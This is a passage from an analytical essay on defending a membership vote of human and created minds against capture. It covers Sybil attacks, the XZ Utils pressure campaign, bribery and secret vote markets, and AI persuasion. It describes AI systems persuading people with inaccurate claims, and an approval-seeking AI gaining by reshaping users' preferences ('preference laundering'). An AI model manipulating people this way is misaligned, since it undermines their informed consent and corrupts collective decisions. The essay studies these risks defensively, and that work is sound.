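The attacker reaches two thirds of the votes in 16 periods. Without a cap, it could do so as fast as it could get candidates approved, so the cap leaves more time to notice the attack. It leaves little time to respond, however, because the attacker passes one third in the second period and can then block repairs. With a cap of 1%, the attacker passes one third in the seventh period and reaches two thirds in the 77th.

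Who fills the places matters at least as much. If half of the newcomers under the 5% cap are independent, the attacker does not pass one third until the sixth period and never reaches half. But a cap makes places scarce, and a creator can crowd out others by submitting many candidates. If it submits 10,000 at once and the set admits approved candidates in order of application, a child born the next day waits about 50 periods. A lottery is no better, since 100 independent candidates among 10,000 created ones would win about 1% of the places. Like the Peerage Bill, a badly designed cap can protect whoever packed the membership first.

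The members could reserve places for each maker or sponsor, although a maker can conceal its role by acting through several companies. They should apply the cap only to votes, because a cap on protection would leave children and new minds unprotected for years just because others applied first.

### Waiting, probation and expiry

Duniter, the software behind the Ğ1 currency, slows down each member instead of the whole community. A member who has taken part in certifying someone must wait five days before doing so again. Isenmann suggested studying how much this rule slows an attack.

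A rough calculation suggests that a waiting time is much more effective if newcomers cannot sponsor anyone during it. Each fake member needs five certifications, so five attackers who each certify once every five days can admit one fake every five days. If only those five can certify, they need about 16 months to admit 100 fakes. If each fake can also certify others five days after joining, admissions speed up as the group grows. Ten attackers and fakes can admit two more every five days, and 50 can admit ten. The group then reaches 100 fakes in about three months, assuming that Duniter's rule on distance between members does not stop them.

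That would be one purpose of a probation period, in which the newcomer has full protection but can neither vote nor sponsor. The other is to allow time for evidence to emerge. A former employee might reveal that a company shaped its minds to approve its candidates, or members might discover that two makers have the same owner. Members would learn less from watching the newcomer itself, and its maker could even pause it for most of the probation to save money.

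Whether a newcomer gets a vote at the end of probation depends heavily on the default. Take the 1,000 voters, 286 of them controlled by the attacker, and the matching threshold of 644 votes. If the newcomer gets a vote unless 644 members object, 90% of the independent members must object to block the newcomer. If the newcomer gets a vote only when 644 members approve, the attacker needs the support of 358 of the 714 independent members, just over half. Requiring approval is much safer, but it also helps the attacker keep independent newcomers waiting.

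Votes could also expire unless their holders renew them. Idena did something similar by making its users take a new test at every session. Expiry is useful because a mind may come under someone's control years after it joined, which an entry test cannot detect.

But making members vote on one another's renewals would be dangerous. With 286 votes, the attacker could oppose the renewal of every independent member, and each would then need support from 90% of the other independent members to stay. A few would fail in every round, increasing the attacker's share in the next. It is safer to let existing voters renew by passing a fixed test, such as showing that they are alive and still control their own keys. This removes the votes of people who have died or lost control of their keys, but it leaves most created voters in place.

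### Challenges and penalties for sponsors

A challenge period, like the one in Proof of Humanity, gives members time to object before an admission takes effect. Challengers there have to prove something definite, such as that two videos show the same person. A challenger to a created voter has the much harder task of proving that its vote depends on its maker's wishes.

A growth cap makes challenges more practical. If a creator submits 10,000 candidates and each takes a day to investigate, one investigator would need more than 27 years to check them all. With a cap of 50 admissions per period, investigators can concentrate on the 50 candidates who would join in that period.

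Some attackers will still get through, so members may want to punish whoever sponsored them. *Sybil-Resilient Coin Minting*, by Poupko and colleagues, describes a currency in which every member gets one coin per round and the sponsors of an exposed Sybil together pay a fine of twice the coins it received. If the Sybil had four sponsors and received 100 coins, each sponsor forgoes its next 50. If a sponsor also turns out to be a Sybil, its own sponsors take on its unpaid fine and are fined twice the coins it received. The system destroys half of the fine to offset the extra coins and uses the rest to reward people who find Sybils.

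Poupko and colleagues simulated a community of 120 members, of whom 20 were Sybils and 40 were their accomplices. Each time the community exposed a Sybil, the accomplices immediately created another. After 10,000 rounds, the number of Sybil coins not yet recovered had levelled off at about 2,000, while the 100 genuine members had received a million coins before fines. The simulation assumed that the community would check everyone within 120 rounds and recognise every Sybil it checked, which is far too optimistic for created voters.

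The penalty also has three weaknesses as a model for a protected set:

- It treats every sponsor of a Sybil as guilty, including those whom someone tricked. Proof of Humanity is harsher still, and in some cases removes everyone who vouched for a false identity. Careful members might respond by refusing to sponsor anyone unfamiliar, including minds that badly need protection.
- When a sponsor dies, any unpaid fine disappears. A creator could build a mind to act as sponsor and shut it down before the fines arrive.
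- In the simplest version, a majority of members decides who is a Sybil. An attacker with a majority could declare its opponents Sybils and fine their friends.

Votes are also harder to recover than coins. The community can destroy any coin to make up for one that a Sybil has spent, but a controlled member's vote may have decided who else joined. Suppose a candidate wins by 510 votes to 490, and members later disqualify 30 of its supporters. Without those 30 votes, the candidate would have lost. But it may since have voted on hundreds of others, and the members would have to recount those votes too. To do that, they would need a record of how each member voted, which means giving up the secret ballot.

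### Undoing the admission of a real mind

All these penalties and retests come from systems in which a Sybil is only an account, so deleting it wrongs nobody. But a created mind may have no other place in the protected set, so removing it could leave it unprotected.

ERGO's retest shows how serious the difference is. If the attacker had 286 members but could solve only 55 puzzles at once, the first retest would remove 231 of them. That would be an excellent result for a computer network. But if the members were real minds and the retest decided who was protected, those 231 would lose their protection because their maker had too few processors. An independent mind would also lose its protection if its computer failed during the retest.

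Removing only the vote is much less harmful. The mind keeps control of its own boundary, and the attacker loses the influence that made the mind useful. If the members later find they were wrong, they can restore the vote, although they may not be able to undo decisions made without it. Removing the vote does not reduce the number of minds the system has to protect, or their claims on resources. It can also be unfair to a mind that votes independently but shares a maker with many that do not.

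Removing protection would end those claims, but a mistake could be fatal. Once a mind is off the list, a night watchman has no duty to stop someone from deleting it, and the members cannot undo a deletion. Losing protection may also harm a mind that nobody attacks, if it made friends, accepted work or gave up other ways of defending itself because it expected the protection to last.

Letting members vote to remove protection from a mind whose maker shaped its views would also make every other member less safe. An attacker could try to persuade members that an inconvenient opponent is such a mind, and the opponent would keep its protection only as long as it could win that argument.

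How far a reversal goes should therefore depend on the reason for it. Evidence that a maker controls a mind's votes is a reason to take away its vote, but not its protection, because the mind may still be able to suffer. A mind made to obey may need protection more than most, particularly from its maker. Only evidence that members had admitted a program with no experiences would be a reason to remove protection, and that evidence would have to be very strong, because philosophers have no accepted test for experience. In doubtful cases protection should continue, because the risk of abandoning a mind that can feel is worse than protecting a program that can't.

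Members could penalise the creator that planned the attack by fining it, taking away its own vote or refusing its candidates for some years. But they must first identify it, and a fine must be large enough to deter it. If capture is worth 1,000 units to the creator and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine has to be about 10,000 units. A creator that expects to control the membership before anyone investigates may not expect to pay the fine.

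The penalty can also hurt created minds that depend on their maker, because a company bankrupted by a fine may stop paying for the computers its minds run on. Members could prevent this by spending the fine on the minds' upkeep first. A designer could also collect the money in advance as a deposit from anyone who creates a mind, but this again makes it harder for poorer people to create one.

### Who decides after capture

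A right to reverse admissions is of little use if only the captured electorate can exercise it. Under the 5% growth cap, the attacker holds 67.3% of the votes after 16 periods. It can then reject every proposal to suspend its members' votes, and under a two-thirds rule it can suspend its opponents' votes. Admissions therefore have to be reversed early, or by somebody other than the current electorate.

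An earlier electorate could decide whether to reverse recent admissions. The attacker still has only 286 of the original 1,000 voters. Under majority rule, the 714 independent members can reverse the admissions if 501 of them, about 70%, vote to do so. But power in any founders' electorate eventually passes to the members who do not age.

An outside court would not depend on the founders' survival, but someone must appoint its judges. If the electorate appoints them, an attacker that captures the electorate will in time control the court too. If the judges choose their own successors, the attacker needs to win over only a few people instead of hundreds.

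The designers could also make new votes lapse after a few years unless the earlier electorate confirms them. Removing the votes then doesn't require anyone to notice the capture in time or win a vote against the attacker. But independent newcomers also lose their votes if the earlier electorate is careless, prejudiced or unable to agree.

Whoever holds the power to reverse admissions becomes a target for the attacker, so the designers should keep that power narrow. If it covered only votes granted after a certain date, an attacker that seized it could stop newer members from voting, but could not take away the founders' votes or anyone's protection.

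## Checking that members' consent is their own

An attacker who cannot create voters can still win an admission vote by changing how existing members vote. In the example with 1,000 members, suppose the attacker controls none of them and 300 would approve its candidates anyway. Under simple majority rule it needs 500 votes, so it must persuade 200 of the 700 members who would refuse. That raises p, the chance that an independent member approves, from 0.3 to 0.5.

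A supermajority threshold of (1 + s)/2 does little to prevent this, because it leaves the decision to a majority of the independent members. A candidate can expect to pass once p exceeds one half, whatever s is.

The boundary constraint would not stop the attacker either. Lies, threats and offers of money all reach a member through perception, so they do not count as infiltration by Critch's measure. An AI system that guarded only against infiltration could register no violation while someone talked 200 members into voting yes.

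### Five ways to change a vote

In the surgery example from *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the patient's consent makes the cut acceptable. Doctors and philosophers usually count consent as valid if the person has the relevant information, has the capacity to understand and weigh it, and decides without anyone forcing or controlling her choice. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that bioethicists use capacity-based accounts to separate autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness has produced.

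Suppose an engineer wants a member called Ines to approve a mind he has built. He could

- tell her, falsely, that the mind can suffer (deception);
- threaten to ruin her business if she votes no (pressure);
- pay her to vote yes (bribery);
- show her three tests that the mind passed and leave out nine that it failed (selective information);
- give her a charming digital companion that, over two years, brings her to care about whatever he cares about (lasting change of preferences).

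| Method | Information | Capacity | Voluntariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Fails | Met | Doubtful |
| Pressure | Met | Usually met | Fails if refusing costs enough |
| Bribery | Met | Met | Usually met |
| Selective information | Doubtful | Met | Met |
| Lasting change of preferences | Can be met | Doubtful | Can be met |

Ines's consent is valid even though she was bribed, because she knows what the mind is, understands the offer and can turn it down. But the engineer has wronged the other members, who will have to live with the newcomer and got nothing for it. Valid consent isn't enough to make a vote legitimate, because a voter decides for everyone, unlike a patient who consents to a risk to her own body. A sold vote also depends on what the buyer wants, so it fails the independence test that Mira and Tomas failed.

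Selective information is hard to rule out because every advocate chooses which facts to present. All three test results are true, and Ines may have only an hour to spend on the question. The members need some standard for what Ines should have heard before they can say that the engineer left out too much.

A lasting change of preferences is even harder to object to. When Ines votes, she may know every relevant fact, reason well and face no threat, so an examiner who interviewed her that day would find nothing wrong. Any fault would lie in how she acquired her preferences.

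### Minds designed to agree

A maker can also build the preference in from the start. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI system's interests in such cases, even if the system is as capable as a human adult. They add that even without deliberate design, if there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies formed a vast, exploited underclass. They also advise against making a mind whose life will probably be wretched, even if it would be glad to exist, because its maker could have engineered that gladness.

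They do not object to designed motives in general, and they think a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. They are concerned with the consenting mind's own welfare. But in an admission vote, the mind may be content while its consent harms everyone else.

Philosophers disagree about whether designing a willing mind wrongs it. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Petersen defended building robots that want to serve, against a consensus that this would be a new form of slavery. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), he applied the argument to sex robots. He argued that such a robot's work could give it pleasure, satisfy its deepest desires and use its full intelligence, so its life could go well on any of the main theories of well-being.

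He thinks the robot could also be free. Humans have built-in cravings for food and sex, yet nobody concludes from this that they lack autonomy. If the robot can reflect on its desires and resist them, and others let it act on its decision, it has as much freedom as a human. Its maker also hasn't deprived it of a better life, because a robot with very different desires would have been a different robot.

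Petersen distinguishes this from brainwashing, which he thinks would be wrong because giving new desires to an existing mind would thwart what it wanted before. By that reasoning, the engineer wrongs Ines when he reshapes her preferences but did not wrong Mira by building her to agree with him, even though both vote as he wishes.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reject Petersen's view. They describe a talking cow that walks up to diners, recommends its own rump and is offended when a customer orders salad. The cow seems to consent to being eaten, and it would be bitterly disappointed to live. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that the cow is the diners' equal but mistakenly values its life less than a moment of someone else's pleasure, because its designers made it that way. This objection doesn't depend on the happiness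 the cow loses by dying. They also doubt that the cow can really consent, because it never had a chance to discover other values.

Another of their examples, Robo-Jeeves, is much closer to a created voter. He is a butler who endorses whatever political views his owner holds. If the owner changes his mind for no good reason, Jeeves has to change his too. The owner's desires do not depend on anyone else in this way.

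Unlike Jeeves, their Sun Probe has values that stay fixed whatever its makers later want. It is a conscious spacecraft built with an overwhelming desire to dive into the sun for science. A voter like Sun Probe would pass a test that changed what it believed about its owner's wishes, which a voter like Jeeves would fail. An engineer who knows what sort of candidate he will submit could build a mind that sincerely and permanently loves candidates of that sort, and it would go on approving them even if he came to regret it.

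Schwitzgebel and Garza compare Sun Probe with a second probe that grows up among other robots, goes to school, considers different ways to live and finally chooses the same mission. By then the two may be identical except for their memories. The second probe's choice is more fully its own because it had time to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose that any AI system with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should get an extended opportunity to explore and change them.

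An admission rule could require such a period before a mind votes. But the example also shows the limits of this requirement, because the second probe ends up wanting exactly what the first one wants. The maker might also choose the school. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that minds free to change their values would be less useful to humans and more dangerous, because nobody could predict their final values.

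Two later works support their view. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy. *Against Safety and Alignment* (Schwitzgebel 2025) argues that humanlike AI systems must have both the freedom and the motivation to choose against human interests, and that this conflicts with some leading approaches to AI safety.

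If Petersen were right, Mira could lead a free and happy life, but the members would still have a problem because the engineer would have settled how one more member votes. Petersen allows that a designed mind could have a good life and leave the world worse off overall. His argument would also make the members' decision harder, since a free and thoughtful Mira has a stronger claim to a vote than a puppet does.

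### How a stranger won control of XZ Utils

An attacker can combine false identities with pressure, as someone apparently did to XZ Utils, a widely used free software package for compressing files. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. A newcomer using the name Jia Tan persuaded him to share control, a decision that resembled an admission vote with a single voter. In 2024 the newcomer used that control to insert a backdoor.

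*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists the steps by date. Tan sent the first of several small, harmless improvements on 29 October 2021. On 22 April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's contributions. On 19 May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained a related version of the software. Collin apologised for his slowness and wrote that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

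The complaints became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy, told him to recognise his limits and suggested he hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. By 30 December Tan was adding changes directly, which, as The Intercept (2024) explains, meant nobody else had to approve them.

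The complaining accounts were probably fakes. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and none of the accounts posted to the project's mailing list again. Nobody has proved who ran them, but according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people believe that somebody created them to bully Collin and then abandoned them.

Kumar and Ens had no vote, so they could only make Collin more likely to say yes. In the terms of the 1,000-member example, the attacker used extra identities to raise p instead of k. Detecting duplicate voters would not have helped, because none of the extra identities voted.

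It is hard to know how much the pressure mattered. Collin mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the worst of the messages, and he did need help. Tan's useful work might have earned the same access eventually. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the pressure worked, which is plausible given how quickly Collin's position changed during June.

Collin's consent most clearly failed the condition that it be informed. He seems to have mistaken a campaign for the impatience of separate users, and he didn't know what Tan intended. His consent was voluntary in the limited sense that he could have refused, though the messages exploited his guilt and exhaustion. Waiting longer might not have helped, since Tan worked for 14 months before gaining direct access and for more than a year after that before inserting the backdoor.

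### What persuasion experiments measure

Pressuring one tired volunteer took several accounts and a few months. To capture a set of 1,000 members, an attacker has to change about 200 minds, which until recently would have needed a large staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could change people's minds better than skilled people could, in four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026.

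In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with a position on UK policy. She then exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, chosen at random, and rated the position again. Nobody told her which kind of partner she had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

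Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human side many advantages. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered the best performers up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later returned after coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

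| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more material. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the systems down and limited them to short messages, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

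Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. An attacker could therefore combine selective information with falsehoods, and members might still feel well informed afterwards.

The share of opponents who changed sides is a closer measure of how people would vote than the 13-point rise on the agreement scale, which does not mean that 13% more people would vote yes. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The attacker in the 1,000-member example needs to convert 200 of 700 opponents, or 29%.

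That comparison probably makes the attack look too easy. Some participants would have given a different rating the second time without any persuasion, and nobody argued the other side. Members of a protected set would have more at stake than someone answering a survey, and many would discuss a candidate with people they trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants and persuaders were strangers, so the AI may not have the same advantage over friends.

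The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

A vote is yes or no, so the share of people who gave anything is a better guide to voting than the amount they gave. On that measure the AI beat the canvassers by only 6 percentage points. Giving away a few pence of unexpected money is also a much smaller decision than granting a permanent vote. The donations show that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say, but we can't use them to estimate p for an admission vote.

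When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. A temporary effect could still be enough for an attacker, because members need to agree with the attacker only on the day of the vote, and admission is usually permanent. It is also unclear how much the effect would fade if an attacker talked to the same members every week.

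### Buying votes

The attacker could pay Ines instead of persuading her. An ordinary vote buyer has to trust the seller, who may take the money and vote as she likes. But if the voting system gives the seller a receipt that proves how she voted, the buyer can wait to see it before paying. Software could also hold the money and release it when it receives the proof, so that neither side has to trust the other.

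Such a market could also be secret. Members could hand control of their voting keys to a program on a sealed processor. The program would cast their votes as the highest bidder asks and pay the members, without revealing to anyone which of them sold. Outsiders would see only ordinary votes. The program's operators could let members prove to buyers how it works without publishing a list of customers. This scheme needs hardware that neither its owner nor an investigator can open, which may be hard to build.

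An attacker can bribe a majority for much less than the harm the vote does. Suppose a candidate needs 500 votes out of 1,000, and admitting it would harm each member by the equivalent of 10 units. The attacker offers to pay every member who votes yes 11 units if exactly 500 members vote yes, which would make each of their votes decisive, and 0.01 units otherwise.

A selfish member now does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If her vote is decisive, she gains 11 units and loses 10. If it isn't, she gets 0.01 units and the result is the same either way. When everyone reasons this way, all 1,000 vote yes and nobody is decisive. The attacker pays 10 units in total, and the members together lose 10,000 from the admission.

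Real members might refuse out of loyalty, or doubt that the attacker would pay the larger sum. They could also agree to vote no, though each would still gain by breaking the agreement. The example shows why a designer should not assume that a very harmful attack will be too expensive to carry out.

### Making influence harder

A secret ballot is the standard defense against this kind of market. As with the landowners' electors, an attacker cannot reliably reward or punish a vote it cannot see. Ford's booth goes further by letting Ines sell one of its fake tokens.

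A secret ballot doesn't stop an attacker from paying opponents to stay at home if the list of who voted is public. The attacker can also promise every member 10 units if the candidate is admitted, without knowing how anyone voted. That offer looks much like an ordinary benefit of admitting a rich newcomer, which members may reasonably take into account. A secret ballot also doesn't help when a member sincerely believes a lie.

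A cooling-off period gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. If the attacker had raised p from 0.3 to 0.5 and the gain shrank as much as the shift in opinions did in the ten-month follow-up, p would fall to about 0.33. The attacker would then need about 250 controlled members to win a simple majority. This figure is unreliable because it applies a result about opinions to a vote, and because the attacker can spend those ten months talking to members again. A rule against all contact might prevent that, but members would then learn nothing new about the candidate while they waited.

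Members could instead vote twice, some months apart, and admit a candidate only if it passes both times. This makes it much harder for a candidate to get in by luck. In the earlier example where the attacker controlled 250 members, a candidate had about a 1 in 40 chance of passing. If members judged afresh each time, its chance of passing both votes would be about 1 in 1,600. In practice most members would probably repeat their first judgement, so the protection would be weaker. A second vote is most useful if something has changed since the first, for example if a journalist has discovered that the test results were false. It offers little protection against a lasting change in members' preferences.

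The members could also appoint an adviser to argue against each candidate. This seems promising because the AI systems in the persuasion experiments argued without opposition. The adviser could present the nine failed tests, and it could be an AI system able to argue as quickly and for as long as the attacker's. It would need accurate facts, since members are poor at spotting false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could decide which positions it will argue for. If one company supplies both the advocate and the adviser, it may be able to decide the vote. Constant opposition would also hurt candidates that deserve admission but seem strange, so each candidate should have an advocate too. Another option is to limit all advocates to short messages at human speed. In the experiments, these limits removed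 the AI's advantage over the best humans, but the limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater.

The members still have to decide whether to count a vote that changed under influence. They could count the vote Ines would have cast before the engineer's companion began to influence her. They would then have to choose how far back to go and explain why her opinion at that time should override her current one.

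### Choosing a baseline

Researchers face the same choice when they train AI systems to serve people whose preferences the systems can change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving a person a cognitive state, θ, which determines how much she values each outcome and which the AI's actions can change. Whoever sets the AI's goal must therefore decide whether to judge outcomes by the values she starts with or by the values she holds at each moment.

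In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob does not want this, and gives the first exposure a value of −100. It turns him into a believer, who values each further exposure at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them, ten exposures score

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800,

so the best plan is to convert him. An AI system that seeks members' approval for its candidates would have a similar reason to change the members.

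Using Bob's initial preferences gives a sensible result if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a believer when the AI first measures his preferences, it will feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely and ignore any doubts he later has. Similarly, an admission rule that treated members' founding opinions as final would hold them to their early prejudices even after they had outgrown them.

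Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems good. Suppose Ines at first refuses to admit any built mind. She then works beside one for a year, comes to see it as a person and votes yes. Her preferences change just as they do in the story of the engineer's companion, and her earlier self opposes both changes. Most people would still call this change learning and the one in the companion story manipulation.

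Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals for an AI system when preferences change. They find that each goal either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. For an admission rule, doing nothing means leaving the list as it is, which may suit the members but leaves deserving candidates unprotected.

Later work has not settled the matter. The paper *static vs dynamic alignment* favors AI systems that follow what people want now over ones that follow what people wanted when the systems were trained. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to past preferences become more misaligned as values change. But the influence in question may have produced people's present preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering",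 in which a system gradually shifts what its users want towards its own objectives and then appears only to serve their wishes.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tries to separate legitimate changes in people's preferences from illegitimate ones. One might rely on the preferences people form after deliberating over all the information in front of them. This fits the idea that Ines learned something by working with a built mind. Somebody still has to judge which changes are legitimate, and members who disagree about a candidate will probably disagree about that too.

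Kanwal and Tran question whether people have an uninfluenced preference to return to. They argue that people form preferences through interaction with other people, tools and institutions, and that even asking about a preference can alter it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the facts are the same. If a designer asked members to record their views before a campaign, the wording of the form would affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge how preferences change over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the changes rest on good evidence.

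A ban on all influence over members' votes would avoid these judgements, but it would also rule out true reports that a candidate can suffer and good arguments that its suffering matters. If nobody may raise p above 0.3, a candidate that 700 of 1,000 members misjudge can never correct them. The ban would also have to cover the candidate's opponents, including an adviser who warns that the test results are false. Members would be left with the opinions they already had, many of which came from other people's influence.

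A narrower method is to let members set their own standard in advance. Before she knows who the candidates are, Ines could write down what kinds of evidence should change her mind and what she would regard as manipulation. She might accept being persuaded by a year of working with a mind, but not by a companion whose owner has a hidden interest in her vote. If her opinion later changed in a way she had ruled out, she could still express it, but her yes would not count towards giving the candidate a vote until she had spent some time away from the influence.

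This would catch the engineer's companion only if someone discovered who owned it. It also gives Ines's earlier self some authority over her later one, and she may not have foreseen a good reason to change her mind. That drawback is easier to accept for voting rights than for protection.
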